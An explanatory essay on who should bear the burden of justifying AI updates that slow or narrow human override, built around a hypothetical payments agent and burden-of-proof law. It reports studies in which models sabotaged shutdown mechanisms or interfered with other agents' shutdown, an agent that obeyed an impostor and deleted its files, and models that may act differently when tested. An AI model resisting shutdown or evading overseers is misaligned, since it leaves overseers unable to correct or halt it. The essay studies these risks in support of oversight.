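# Who must justify changes that weaken human override of deployed AI systems

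## What human override is and who can weaken it

Human override is the practical ability of an authorised person to correct, halt or roll back an AI system, or to set aside its output. A nurse overrides a system by ignoring a wrong dosage suggestion, and an engineer does so by disconnecting a trading program from the market. The overseer is whoever holds this authority, which may be an operator, the deployer (the organisation that uses the system in its own work), the developer (the organisation that built the system and can still alter it) or a regulator.

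Public debate about override mostly concerns whether AI systems should have an off switch. In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked a panel of experts to consider one for advanced AI models, according to The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026). But a switch that works at release may not stay as effective, because developers keep changing AI systems after people have begun to rely on them. Changes they make for speed or convenience can slow the switch or reduce its reach.

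### How a deployed system keeps changing

Most current AI products are built around a model, a very large set of numbers that training has adjusted to turn an input into a useful output. Ordinary software surrounds the model. *The Law of Stop*, by the law professor Oren Perez (2026), uses an email to show the difference between the two. The model only outputs a request to send the email, and a program with access to the account carries it out. An AI agent is a system with direct access to tools such as browsers, file systems and payment services, so it takes actions that a chatbot would only describe. The model, the surrounding software and the tools can all change after release, and different people decide on each.

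Developers decide when to retrain a model, and customers who use it over the internet often get the new version without doing anything. Developers can also quickly retrain the safety filters around a model. In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew two of its models after a US export-control directive. Perez recounts that the company restored access in stages, finishing on 1 July, after it had trained a classifier (a filter that screens requests) to block a known way around the safeguards. This change tightened control, but a developer could loosen control the same way in about the same time.

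Developers and deployers share control over an agent's tools and permissions. The developer decides what the agent can connect to, and the deployer usually decides which accounts and passwords to give it. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* points out that an agent that checks invoices doesn't need permission to release money. However, a deployer can quickly grant that permission.

Instructions are even easier to change. Most systems run under a system prompt, a standing text that takes priority over anything the user types. Developers and deployers can both write and edit parts of it without retraining the model.

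The deployer or a cloud company may make decisions about the infrastructure, which consists of the servers, the connections between them and the backups. The program and the model ordinarily run on different firms' machines. Backup servers that keep a service running through a crash may also keep it running when somebody tries to switch it off.

Several organisations can weaken an override, and some may do it without knowing. The developer can affect the most deployments, because a single update can go to every deployer at once.

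### The parts of an override

An override needs five things to work: somebody who notices the problem, authority for that person to act on it, a technical means of acting, a system that complies, and effects that are reversible enough that stopping still does some good. Perez divides override slightly differently, into what can be interrupted, who may interrupt it, what evidence justifies doing so, and whose knowledge counts. He treats resistance and irreversible effects as ways a stop can fail. The five-part version is more convenient for judging updates because an update can damage one part and leave the others unchanged.

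To override a system, an overseer must first notice that something is wrong. Perez describes an ordinary assistant that drifts beyond its task one reasonable step at a time, so that no single step looks worth stopping. Software can help overseers notice. In a study he cites by Dhodapkar and Pishori, a monitor caught about 95% of violations, with an average of 3.7 steps' warning. An update that removed such a monitor would weaken human override even if the stop button still worked, because the overseer would have no reason to press it.

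Authority fails in another of his scenarios, where an agent lets a connected oven overheat and the only person in the kitchen is a child, who can see the danger but has no account on the system and so no permission to intervene. Authority can also be too loose. Perez reports a real case in which a stranger took on the owner's display name and told an agent to shut down. The agent obeyed without checking who he was, and it also deleted its files and gave him administrator rights. The definition of override includes the word "authorised" to exclude cases like this, where an agent is very easy to stop but the wrong person stops it.

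The technical means of override are usually spread across several parts of a system. Perez counts at least six places where someone might halt an agentic system: the model, the interfaces to its tools, the server that runs the program, the servers that run the model, the processors and the power supply. The model's provider typically controls the model and its servers. The deployer controls the tool interfaces, and a cloud company may control the program's server. A halt at any one of these places is partial. If the provider stops the model from producing new output, other software may still carry out instructions the model has already issued. If the deployer cuts off one tool, the program may retry or find another route.

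Compliance has attracted the most research, but it is easy to read too much into the results. In more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, Schlatter and colleagues found that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, in up to 97% of runs for the worst model, even when explicitly told to allow shutdown. Perez reports that most models resisted more often when the experimenters moved that instruction from the user's message into the system prompt. A developer might well make that edit in an update, expecting it to reduce resistance. According to Financial Express' *AI 'kill switch' explained*, a newer study of 17 models by Knecht, Schaller, Summerfield and Hagendorff found that agents interfered with another agent's shutdown in 38.3% of multi-agent runs, compared with 8.4% of control runs.

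These settings are artificial, though, and models often suspect they are being tested. A benchmark of realistic and harmless scenarios, which Perez also cites, measured resistance to shutdown at roughly 16%. A model's resistance also has no effect until the surrounding program acts on it, so an overseer who can revoke the program's credentials or cut its connection does not need the model's cooperation. This works only if the overseer still controls those credentials after the next update.

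Reversibility is the part of human override that people most easily forget. Perez imagines an agent that sells an investment portfolio faster than its owner can read the confirmations. The owner can stop the agent, but reversing the trades will be slow and costly, and some of the loss will remain. In a more severe scenario, an agent takes a country's desalination plants offline. Stopping the agent does not restore the water supply, and the plants need days to recover.

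Even with all five parts in place, people may not use an override, and one that exists only in a manual gives them little practical ability to intervene. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a Boston-area transit station and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders walked past for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders about the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a second person that July, someone used the stop button within about two minutes.

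### Seeing a problem and being able to stop it

Laws and company policies often call for "human oversight" where they also seem to mean override. The EU AI Act, for example, puts its requirement for a stop button in its article on human oversight. A system can have one without the other, so an argument about updates that treats them as the same will soon go wrong.

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, reviewed how writers on management and AI use "oversight" and "control" and found considerable confusion. They propose keeping "control" for operational measures that people set up before a system runs, or use while it runs, to prevent failures. "Oversight" would then cover governance and review after the fact, such as accident reporting. They observe that oversight can prevent harm only if people also have some control. An alarm that flags an anomaly is useful because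 a person can then step in, and without that ability it only produces a record.

Override does not match their "control" exactly, because their term also includes limits that training or a system prompt builds in, which work without anyone acting. They also class an appeal to a human reviewer as oversight, but a reviewer who can set the machine's decision aside is exercising override. Their central distinction between the ability to see and review and the ability to change or stop still holds.

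Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, describes interventions that fall between monitoring a system and shutting it down. In his example of a self-parking car, the driver might pause the car until a group of small children has passed, take the wheel for a minute to avoid the roots of a tree, or tell the car to turn earlier this once. The automation resumes after each of these, which for Herrmann distinguishes an intervention from an emergency stop. He wants the interface to show what the process is doing, present the possible interventions clearly, and let the user start, end and undo one quickly. Both such interventions and emergency stops count as override. A deployer that has only an emergency stop may well hesitate to use it over one doubtful invoice.

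Herrmann regards review and intervention as inseparable, because a person has to see that something is going wrong before reacting to it. That seems right, but an overseer can also see a problem without being able to override the system. So the same update can improve oversight and weaken override. For example, it might add detailed logs of every action but make each action harder to undo, and the developer could still truthfully say that oversight had improved.

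### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez has the largest body of evidence on whether AI systems are stopped in practice. He used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms maintained by the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative. His May 2026 copy held 1,480 incidents going back to 2003. He set 80 aside to develop his coding rules and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently code the other 1,400 for whether AI was central to the harm, what (if anything) had stopped the system, and whether a stop would have been feasible. Where their codes differed, Perez either decided the case himself or applied rules he had registered in advance. He excluded 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental, which left 1,213.

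In 972 of the 1,213 incidents, about 80%, nothing stopped the system. In 340 of these, a stop was available but nobody used it. In the other 632, about 52% of all incidents, there was no usable stop. One was possible, but either nobody had built the technology or nobody had the power to require its use. Financial Express reported the share with "no usable stop" as 80%, which the coding in the October 2026 version of the paper does not support.

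Of the 632 cases, Perez found that the missing element was legal or institutional in 506 and technical in 126. His example is COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. American courts used it for years in bail and sentencing while critics documented its errors and racial skew. Switching it off posed no engineering problem, but neither the courts that heard the challenges nor anyone else halted it. Of the 241 stops that did occur, only 32 were technical cutoffs inside the system, and the rest came from companies, platforms, courts and agencies.

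Perez's breakdown leaves unclear how far the four-to-one ratio applies to an agent that moves money, because such an agent belongs to two groups with opposite patterns. The gap was legal in 128 cases and technical in 11 where the harm was economic, but legal in 5 and technical in 30 where the system was agentic. The agentic group is also small, and only six of its 30 technical gaps involved software agents. Nearly all the others involved vehicles or robots.

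The ratio also depends on a coding rule. Perez instructed the models to treat harms from AI-generated content that spreads through platforms, such as deepfakes, as legal gaps. Both models cited that rule in 249 of the 506 legal cases. Reclassifying all 249 as technical would lower the legal share from 80% to about 41%. That is an extreme test, and Perez's own checks, which reclassify only 78 cases, give 68% or 77%. He still accepts that the finding depends heavily on how these harms are classified. The models agreed on feasibility in only about 60% of incidents before he resolved their disagreements. When he re-examined 24 mostly difficult cases on which they had agreed, he changed five.

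The 80% figure is more reliable, but it comes from a catalogue of things that went wrong. Stops that prevent harm seldom make the news, so the figure is not the rate at which people fail to stop AI systems in general. Perez also coded each system as it stood when the harm occurred, without tracing whether an earlier update had weakened a stop that once worked. We therefore cannot tell from his numbers how many of the missing stops were lost that way.

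### A payments agent and its update

Here is a hypothetical example of such an update, with invented numbers. A company uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers, and a clerk who watches the queue can halt the agent within 5 seconds. The developer then releases an update that lets the agent pass work to other services, such as one that converts currencies and another that checks bank details. Payments go faster, but a halt now takes 4 minutes, and 6% of pending instructions go out anyway.

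The clerk notices problems as well as she did before, has the same authority, and presses the same button, and the agent itself still obeys. But the technical means of halting no longer reach everything in time, and some actions become harder to reverse. If 200 instructions are pending when she spots a forged invoice, about 12 will go out after she orders the halt, and the company will have to ask the recipients for its money back.

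Nobody intended to weaken the halt, and the developer can point out that the update gets suppliers paid sooner. The company may not learn that the halt now takes 4 minutes instead of 5 seconds until it needs to use it. Must the developer show that the weaker halt is acceptable before releasing the update, or may it release the update unless the company, a regulator or somebody else shows that the change is harmful?

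## Which changes impair override, and compared with what

An impairing change makes human override slower, less reliable, narrower in reach or available to fewer people. The payments update clearly qualifies, because the clerk's halt now takes 4 minutes instead of 5 seconds and no longer stops every instruction. Many updates are harder to classify, and the answer can depend on which earlier version is used for comparison.

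### What the definition covers

An update can improve override in one respect and worsen it in another. Suppose the developer of the payments agent lets ten employees halt it instead of one, but requires two of them to confirm, so a halt takes 40 seconds instead of 5. A change is impairing if it makes any one property of override worse, so this one qualifies. The developer may be right that nine extra people are worth 35 seconds, but if it could weigh the gain against the loss before anyone else looked, nobody else would learn of the loss. Calling a change impairing doesn't mean it is wrong, and some restrictions on override make a system safer.

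To count as impairing override, a change must also reduce an authorized person's ability to override the agent. For example, an update that makes the agent check who is speaking before it obeys an order to stop impairs override only if the check delays the authorized clerk or locks her out.

Optional features are harder to classify. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, normally asks the user to approve each command or file change. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a setting in which software approves or blocks these actions in the user's place. Offering the setting does not impair override for a user who leaves it off. Making it the default would, and so would letting employees switch it on where their employer had relied on manual approval.

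People also loosen control without any update. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. An employer may have good reason to worry about that, but the developer has made no change that it would need to justify.

### Changes to the stop and changes around it

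Some updates alter the means of override directly, most obviously by removing or narrowing a stop function. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls on developers to provide graduated interventions, from slowing an agent down to pausing, isolating and finally terminating it. Suppose an update to the payments agent removes the clerk's ability to hold a single supplier's payments and leaves her only the full halt. The halt works as fast as before, but to check one doubtful invoice she must now delay payments to every other supplier as well, so she will probably let more doubtful invoices through.

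Herrmann describes a plant operator who receives an AI-generated warning that a pump needs replacing. The operator can reject the warning or raise the pressure threshold for this one case. An update that kept the plant's emergency stop but removed those two options would also narrow override.

Retraining can change how readily the system accepts correction. Tests in 2025 and 2026 found some models interfering with shutdown in controlled settings, so a developer can't assume that a retrained model will comply as readily as the old one. In a more ordinary case, a developer might train the payments agent to give up less easily when a bank's website fails, and then find that it also keeps returning to a payment after the clerk has told it to drop the matter. *Position* (2026), which argues that AI safety requires effective control during use, lists persistence among its requirements, meaning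 that a control signal should still hold after a long exchange, after the agent has used other tools and after later adaptation.

Other updates change the conditions in which people use the stop, not the stop itself. Speed is the simplest example. If a halt takes 30 seconds and the agent sends two payments a minute, one payment goes out after the clerk presses the button. If an update raises the pace to forty a minute, twenty go out.

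Added autonomy can have a similar effect. Anthropic looked at how other companies' software uses its models and found some human involvement in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on highly complex ones. An update that lets customers hand over harder tasks may therefore reduce human involvement, even if it doesn't change any controls.

It can be hard to tell which update was responsible, though. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile length of Claude Code runs grew from under 25 minutes to over 45, while the median stayed at around 45 seconds. The growth was smooth across model releases, so a regulator might not find a single update that caused it. Anthropic suggests that users' increasing trust and ambition explain part of the growth, along with improvements to the product.

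Developers can also make a system's reasoning harder to inspect. An update might replace the payments agent's working notes with a one-line summary, which is tidier and may protect trade secrets. Perez reports that researchers already regard readable reasoning as a source of evidence that could easily disappear. Even complete records may not help much if they are scattered. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, warning signs can drift over time, show up only in aggregate or be spread across several components. Losing the notes impairs override if the clerk now takes longer to catch and stop a forged invoice. If she catches forgeries just as quickly from the bank details, the update has reduced oversight without impairing override.

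Dependence is the hardest case, because the stop control may work perfectly and still be too disruptive to use. If a hospital has used an AI system to plan its shifts for two years, and the staff who knew how to do it by hand have left, halting the system would leave the next day's wards without nurses. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that extended use of AI also wears down the mental skills that good oversight requires. Their position paper draws on older research into automation, so it doesn't establish how fast this happens with current agents.

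In Anthropic's data, new users interrupted Claude Code in 5% of its turns and experienced users in around 9%, which gives some reason to doubt that users simply become passive. But the figures don't show whether the experienced users could still do the work themselves. Even if they couldn't, dependence that grows through ordinary use is not a change to the system. A developer does make an impairing change if it removes a hospital's manual planning mode, because the hospital then has nothing to fall back on after the system is halted.

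The developer's intention doesn't affect whether a change counts as impairing override. One developer might knowingly remove a confirmation step because customers find it annoying, while the payments developer only wanted faster payments, but the forged invoice gets paid in both cases. Intention does affect how people learn of the change, because a developer can announce a restriction it chose but will discover an accidental one only by measuring override after the update.

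### A more capable model with the same stop button

A developer might replace a deployed model with a more capable one and leave the stop mechanism unchanged. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines a "capability-control gap" as the capabilities of AI systems minus the combined capacity of developers, governments and others to understand, constrain and interrupt them. The gap widens whenever capability grows faster than control. Nearly every upgrade would impair override if any widening of the gap counted as impairment.

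They don't draw that conclusion themselves. Neither quantity has an agreed unit, and a wider gap doesn't prove that control is inadequate, because the existing safeguards may be stronger than necessary. An unchanged gap may already be unsafe.

A more useful test is what happens when someone presses the stop button. If the new model reads invoices more accurately and a halt still stops everything within 5 seconds, override is as good as it was. If the new model works so fast that twenty payments go through before the system stops, instead of one, the upgrade impairs override. Greater capability alone doesn't count as impairment, but it is a good reason to measure override again.

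Greater capability can also make the measurements less trustworthy. The second International AI Safety Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), notes that models now more often distinguish between test settings and real use. Perez adds that a more capable system might limit its misbehaviour to what overseers would miss, so a fall in recorded incidents wouldn't show that the risk had fallen. This matters most where stopping the system relies on the model's cooperation, and much less where it works by revoking the agent's credentials.

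### Releasing a model's weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, lets anyone download and run a copy. While a developer hosts a model, it can monitor use, revoke access, update the safeguards or discontinue the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that the developer loses all these powers over each downloaded copy. Whoever holds the copy can remove its safety mechanisms or build it into an agent, and the developer may never know.

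Once a developer has published a model's weights, no later update can undo the release. In 2024, Microsoft researchers published the model WizardLM 2 and deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required test. According to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*, several people had already downloaded it, and copies were soon all over the internet. OpenAI acknowledged the same limit when it published the weights of two models the following year. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that attackers could retrain the models for harm and that OpenAI would then be unable to add safeguards or revoke access. The larger model is now downloaded more than 3 million times a month from a single website, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026).

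Developers can embed identifying signals in a model so that investigators can trace modified copies to their source. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that these signals are harder to sustain once other people hold the weights. Tracing a copy also doesn't shut it down.

Publishing weights also gives some overseers more control. A hospital that runs its own copy can halt it without asking the developer, and the developer can't push an update that slows the halt. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* lists private deployment, independent auditing and less dependence on a few providers among the benefits. But the hospital's gain doesn't restore the developer's ability to recall the model, or that of a regulator who would have acted through the developer. Anthropic could withdraw its two models in June 2026 because it still controlled access to them. Publishing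 weights that the developer had kept private therefore permanently impairs override.

When a model's weights are public from the first day, there is no earlier state in which the developer could recall it, so only an absolute minimum standard could catch the release. The evidence must therefore also come before release. OpenAI retrained gpt-oss-120b as an attacker might, and found that existing open models scored nearly as well as the retrained version on most of its biological tests. That finding bears on how much harm the release could add, but the release still can't be reversed.

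### Measuring override

Five measures cover most of the ways an update can weaken override: how long a halt takes, what share of running copies and pending actions it reaches, how often it succeeds, what share of effects someone can reverse, and how many people are able to act. Each measure can mislead if the developer defines it loosely.

The time to halt should run from the order to the system's last action, because a screen may show "stopped" well before then. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) observes that designers have to decide whether an interrupted agent aborts at once or finishes its current step. The share of pending actions that the halt order reaches shows the effect of that choice. If the agent runs as several copies at once, the measure should also count how many stop.

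A halt succeeds if it meets a stated standard, such as stopping all activity within a minute. Financial Express lists as one requirement for a reliable kill switch that the system can't restart through another connected process, so testers should keep watching after the agent stops. They should also test whether people use the switch when they're supposed to. Perez cites a finding that pilots break off only about 3% of unstable landing approaches, although the rules require them to. A drill in which an engineer presses the button on cue would miss that kind of failure.

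Averages can hide irreversible effects. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the agent actions it sampled were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but at that rate an agent that takes 500 actions would take about four that nobody could undo. Anthropic's own model classified the actions. Nearly half came from software engineering, where people can often restore an earlier version, so the rate could be very different for an agent that sends money.

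The number of people able to act should include only those who know how. In another of Perez's examples, Washington's transit authority initially did not publicise its escalator stop buttons because it feared pranks. Everyone on the escalators could reach a button, but many probably didn't know it was there. The authority put up prominent signs only after a rider was strangled when an escalator caught their clothing.

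The measures for the payments agent might look like this. The times and the 94% follow from the example, and the other figures are newly invented.

| Measure | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Time to halt | 5 seconds | 4 minutes |
| Pending instructions stopped | 100% | 94% |
| Halts completed within one minute | 99% | 0% |
| Released payments the company can recover | 90% | 60% |
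| People able to halt the agent | 1 | 1 |

When 200 payments are pending, 12 escape, and the company recovers about seven of them and loses the other five. Before the update, it would have lost none. If the developer reported only the number of people able to act and the share of halts completed within five minutes, both figures could be unchanged, and override would appear unharmed. The choice of measures and of the standard for success can therefore determine a test's result before anyone runs it.

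A developer may also be unable to fill in such a table alone. Anthropic says it has no reliable way to link separate requests from a customer's software into one session, and it may not see human review that happens later. The deployer knows whether a bank returned the money. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* makes whoever controls the environment where an agent runs responsible for reversing the agent's effects when necessary, which may be the deployer, the platform or both. Measuring reversibility therefore requires their records as well as the developer's.

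### Choosing the baseline

Whether a change impairs override depends on the baseline, the earlier state with which someone compares the changed system. In a test of Claude Code's automatic approval, the software let through 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. Anthropic calls the feature a substantial improvement for users who had switched off all permission checks, but "arguably a regression" for those who carefully approve every action by hand.

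Few people may be that careful. Users accept 93% of Claude Code's requests for approval, and Anthropic warns that people who see many such requests stop paying close attention, though the high rate could also mean that most requests are harmless. Manual approval may work less well than intended, so a fair baseline should record how people actually used it. But a developer could exploit such a baseline by making its product ask so often that users click without reading, which would make the approval step look worthless and its removal look harmless. The baseline should therefore also record what an attentive overseer could have done.

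The most obvious baseline is the previous version. It is convenient because the developer usually still has that version and can run the two side by side. The comparison also isolates the effect of the latest update. Its weakness is that small losses accumulate. Small differences can arise by chance, so a practical test has to tolerate some loss, say 2%. Suppose a halt originally reaches every pending instruction, and each of ten updates reduces its reach by 1%. Every update passes, but after all ten the halt reaches only about 90.4% of instructions (0.99^10), so it misses about 19 out of 200.

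The third update would have failed a comparison with the first version, because by then the halt reaches 97.0% of instructions, a loss of 3%. If a developer released one such update a week for a year, all 52 would pass the last-version test, but by the end the halt would reach only about 59% of pending instructions.

The first version that a deployer or regulator approved is therefore a better baseline for guarding against drift. Whoever approves an agent needs to record its tools, permissions and instructions along with the model, or nobody will be able to reconstruct that baseline later. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that the EU AI Act tacitly assumes that a system has clear boundaries at deployment and that its risks stay fairly stable afterwards. An agent whose tools and permissions keep changing fits that assumption poorly.

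Renewing approval can also restart the drift. If a regulator renews its approval every year and measures later changes against the newly approved system, a 2% tolerance allows a further 2% loss each time. After five renewals, the halt could again be down to about 90% of its original effectiveness. The regulator needs to keep using the original measurements as the baseline unless it openly decides to accept a weaker override.

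The choice of baseline also affects improvements. Suppose a developer cuts the time a system takes to halt from 5 seconds to 2, then later lets it return to 5. The last-version test would flag the return, but the first-version test would not. A rule could compare every update with the best version so far, but each improvement would then become a permanent obligation, and a developer might reasonably decide not to make it.

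An absolute minimum, such as a halt within 30 seconds that reaches 99% of pending actions, doesn't require comparison with an earlier version, so it can apply to a first release and catch a system that was never adequate. However, it lets a developer weaken override until it barely meets the minimum. A 5-second halt could slow to 29 seconds and still pass. One number also can't suit every system. A 30-second limit might suit the payments agent but be dangerous at a chemical plant. Perez points out that an abrupt halt there can cause the release of material it was meant to prevent, so operators have to shut the plant down in a set order.

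The first approved version should be the main baseline for deciding whether a change impairs override. It catches gradual losses, and unlike a general minimum, it reflects what this system's overseers could once do. The last version is still useful for finding the update that did the damage, and a minimum is necessary where the original override was poor or nobody ever approved it. If the first approved version also had the 5-second halt, the payments update fails against both that version and the last one. It would pass if the only rule were a minimum that allowed five minutes for a halt and a 10% loss of pending instructions.

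## What it means to bear the burden of justification

The payments update clearly weakens human override, but that doesn't settle whether the developer may release it. Somebody has to weigh faster payments against a slower halt, and the evidence may not show which matters more. A burden of justification determines who must supply that evidence and who loses if it is inconclusive.

### Production, persuasion and presumption

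Lawyers use "burden of proof" to mean two things. The burden of production is the duty to present evidence on a question. *Burden of Proof* (Kaplow, 2012) describes it as how much evidence a party must present to avoid losing by default. The burden of persuasion is the risk of losing if the evidence leaves the question unsettled.

The outcome of an American dispute over a disabled boy's schooling depended on which side bore the burden of persuasion. According to Quimbee's summary, *Schaffer v. Weast*, a district court sent the case back to an administrative judge with instructions to put the burden on the school system. The judge found the evidence evenly balanced and therefore ruled for the parents. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Schaffer v. Weast* decision (2005) put the burden back on the parents, because the party seeking relief typically bears it.

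Under that default, who bears the burden for an AI update depends on who has to ask for something, so the default doesn't tell us who should bear it. The developer bears the burden if it needs permission to release the update. If it doesn't need permission, the company that uses the agent would have to seek an order to stop the update, and the burden would shift to that company.

An agency can't always change the default burden on its own authority. The US Department of Labor had a "true doubt" rule, under which a benefits claimant won if the evidence was evenly balanced, but the Supreme Court rejected it in 1994.

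A rebuttable presumption is a conclusion that a decision-maker takes as true until someone shows otherwise. A rule might presume that an impairing change is unacceptable. What the developer would then have to show depends on the kind of presumption. Under the Federal Rules of Evidence's *Rule 301. Presumptions in Civil Cases Generally*, the party facing a presumption only has to produce evidence against it, and the burden of persuasion stays with the party who had it originally. The Idaho Supreme Court's *Idaho Rules of Evidence Rule 301. Presumptions in Civil Cases Generally* adds that the evidence must be enough for reasonable people to reject the presumed conclusion. If the party doesn't produce that much, the court treats the conclusion as proved. North Dakota Courts go further and require the party to prove that the conclusion is false.

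Suppose a trial of the payments update shows that suppliers get their money sooner, but leaves it unclear whether this benefit outweighs the drawback of payments that a halt fails to stop. In the table, the objector is whoever opposes the update, such as the company or a regulator.

| Who bears the burdens | Nobody offers evidence | The evidence is evenly balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Objector bears both | Update goes out | Update goes out |
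| Developer must produce evidence, objector must persuade | Update waits | Update goes out |
| Developer bears both | Update waits | Update waits |

A presumption like the federal one produces the middle row. It would at least make the developer measure how long a halt takes, so the company would learn about the 4 minutes before it needed to stop a payment. But the developer could then release the update based on an inconclusive trial. If the evidence were clear, all three arrangements would lead to the same decision.

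The standard of proof sets how strong the evidence must be to meet the burden of persuasion. American civil courts usually require a "preponderance of the evidence", and criminal courts require proof "beyond a reasonable doubt". A criminal jury acquitted O.J. Simpson of murder, but he lost a civil suit over the same deaths. Some scholars interpret these standards as probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* gives more than 50% for preponderance, around 75% to 80% for an intermediate standard called "clear and convincing evidence", and perhaps 95% for reasonable doubt. If the evidence made it 65% likely that the payments update was acceptable, the developer would meet the preponderance standard but not the other two.

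### How the burden differs from other rules

A ban on weakening the halt would block the payments update however good the developer's reasons were. Under a burden of justification, the developer could release the update after making its case. A duty to disclose would require the developer to publish the new halt time, and a duty to notify would require it to tell the company or a regulator before the release. Either notice could warn the clerk in time, but the developer could still release the update even if someone objected.

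Kaplow treats driving licences, medical licences and permits for nuclear plants as ways of deciding in advance which future conduct to allow. Applicants usually have to justify themselves, though he notes that some licences are closer to registration and may only record that someone paid a fee. A burden of justification can also exist without a licence. For example, a law could require the developer to write down its case for an update before releasing it, and let a regulator examine that case later.

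Liability after harm leaves the decision to the developer, which pays if a court finds it responsible. As Kaplow explains, the prospect of paying deters harmful conduct but also discourages some harmless conduct, because courts make mistakes. Liability also leads developers to drop the updates they value least. An official who decides in advance without knowing what each update is worth will refuse valuable and trivial ones alike whenever the evidence is weak. A regulator that can refuse updates therefore needs evidence of their benefits as well as their risks.

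### Justifying a change and proving a system safe

To justify a change, a developer has to show that the reasons for it outweigh its drawbacks. This differs from proving a system safe, which requires showing that the risk is below some limit, whatever the earlier version was like. If a developer slows an agent's halt from 5 seconds to 8 just to make the screen tidier, the agent may still be safe, but the developer has a poor reason for weakening human override. An update that blocks a common fraud but slightly slows the halt may be well justified even if the agent remains unsafe.

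A justification also has to consider alternatives. Suppose the developer could make each connected service hold an instruction for a few seconds, so that the clerk's halt still reached it in time. The developer could then get most of the gain in speed without the 4-minute halt, and could no longer use that gain to justify it.

### Deriving a standard of proof

How sure should a decision-maker be that an update is harmless before allowing it? Suppose the update brings a benefit B if it is harmless and a net loss L if it is harmful, and let p be the probability that it is harmful. Keeping the old version counts as zero. The expected value of releasing the update is then

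(1 − p)B − pL.

This is positive when B is greater than p(B + L), so the decision-maker should allow the update only if

p < B/(B + L).

Suppose the payments update saves the company $10,000 a year, but a harmful version would also let through a $200,000 fraud. The net loss, after the saving, would be $190,000. The limit on the probability of harm is then 10,000/(10,000 + 190,000), or 5%. Only the ratio of B to L matters, so B = 1 and L = 19 give the same answer. The developer would have to show that the update is more than 95% likely to be harmless.

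The same reasoning applies to trials. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a court should convict only when guilt is more than 90% likely. *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding* (Günther, 2026) also derives a judge's threshold by minimising the expected loss from a decision.

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, which matches the ordinary civil standard. Kaplow doubts that this standard has much justification beyond 50% being an obvious number to choose. He argues that in decisions about what someone may do in future, the two mistakes would be equally bad only by coincidence. An examiner should be surer of a driver who will carry hazardous substances than of an ordinary one. Similarly, a change that makes an AI agent slower to halt might need much stronger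 evidence if the agent pays invoices than if it books meeting rooms.

Kaplow also points out that the decision depends on how common harmful cases are. Suppose that 10% of updates like this one are harmful, and that a trial passes 90% of the harmless updates and 20% of the harmful ones. Out of 1,000 updates, 810 harmless ones and 20 harmful ones would pass. An update that passed would have a 2.4% chance of being harmful (20/830), which is under the 5% limit. But if 30% of such updates were harmful, 630 harmless ones and 60 harmful ones would pass, and the chance would be 8.7% (60/690). The developer would deserve permission in the first case but not in the second, even with the same trial result.

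### What the formula leaves out

The most serious problem is that p may be unknown. Perez's incident data, for example, don't show how often an earlier update had weakened the override that later failed. If reasonable estimates of p run from 1% to 20%, the update may be acceptable under the formula at one end of the range but not at the other, and taking the midpoint would only hide the disagreement.

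The burden of persuasion matters most in this situation. If the developer bears it, the developer must delay the update until better evidence brings even the higher estimates below 5%. If the objector bears it, the update goes out unless the objector shows that even the lower estimates are above 5%.

The evidence may also be incomplete. The legal scholar Dale Nance, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that a court should have all the evidence it would reasonably expect from a conscientious investigation. A developer that tested the halt only on quiet afternoons might report a low probability of harm because it left out busy mornings. Before relying on that estimate, a decision-maker should ask what the developer didn't test.

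The formula also compares releasing the update now with never releasing it, but the developer could instead run another trial and release it next month. Waiting would forgo one month's savings, but the trial might reveal a fault that would have cost much more. Waiting is especially valuable before an irreversible step such as publishing a model's weights, because the developer can still take that step later.

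Finally, B and L are totals, so they don't show who gains and who loses. Most of the benefit might go to the developer while its customers bear the loss. An update could pass the test and still be unfair to them.

### Where the idea came from

The best-known argument for putting the burden on whoever proposes a risky activity is the precautionary principle from environmental policy. It holds that people should guard against serious harm before science has fully established the danger. The 1992 Rio Declaration used a mild version, which said that a lack of full scientific certainty was no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Under this version, anyone who wanted such a measure still had to argue for it.

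In January 1998, 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. Their statement, which the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN) publishes, puts the burden of proof on the proponent of an activity instead of the public. It applies when an activity "raises threats of harm", so someone must first identify a threat. A rule about changes that weaken human override could have a clearer trigger, because the developer can measure whether a change makes the system slower to halt.

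Critics objected that the precautionary principle ignores benefits. The physicist Freeman Dyson complained in 2001 that it forbids any action with even a remote chance of irreparable ecological damage, however great the possible advantages. This objection would be fair against a rule that required developers to prove there was no risk, but it has less force against a burden of justification, which lets developers argue that the benefits are worth the risk.

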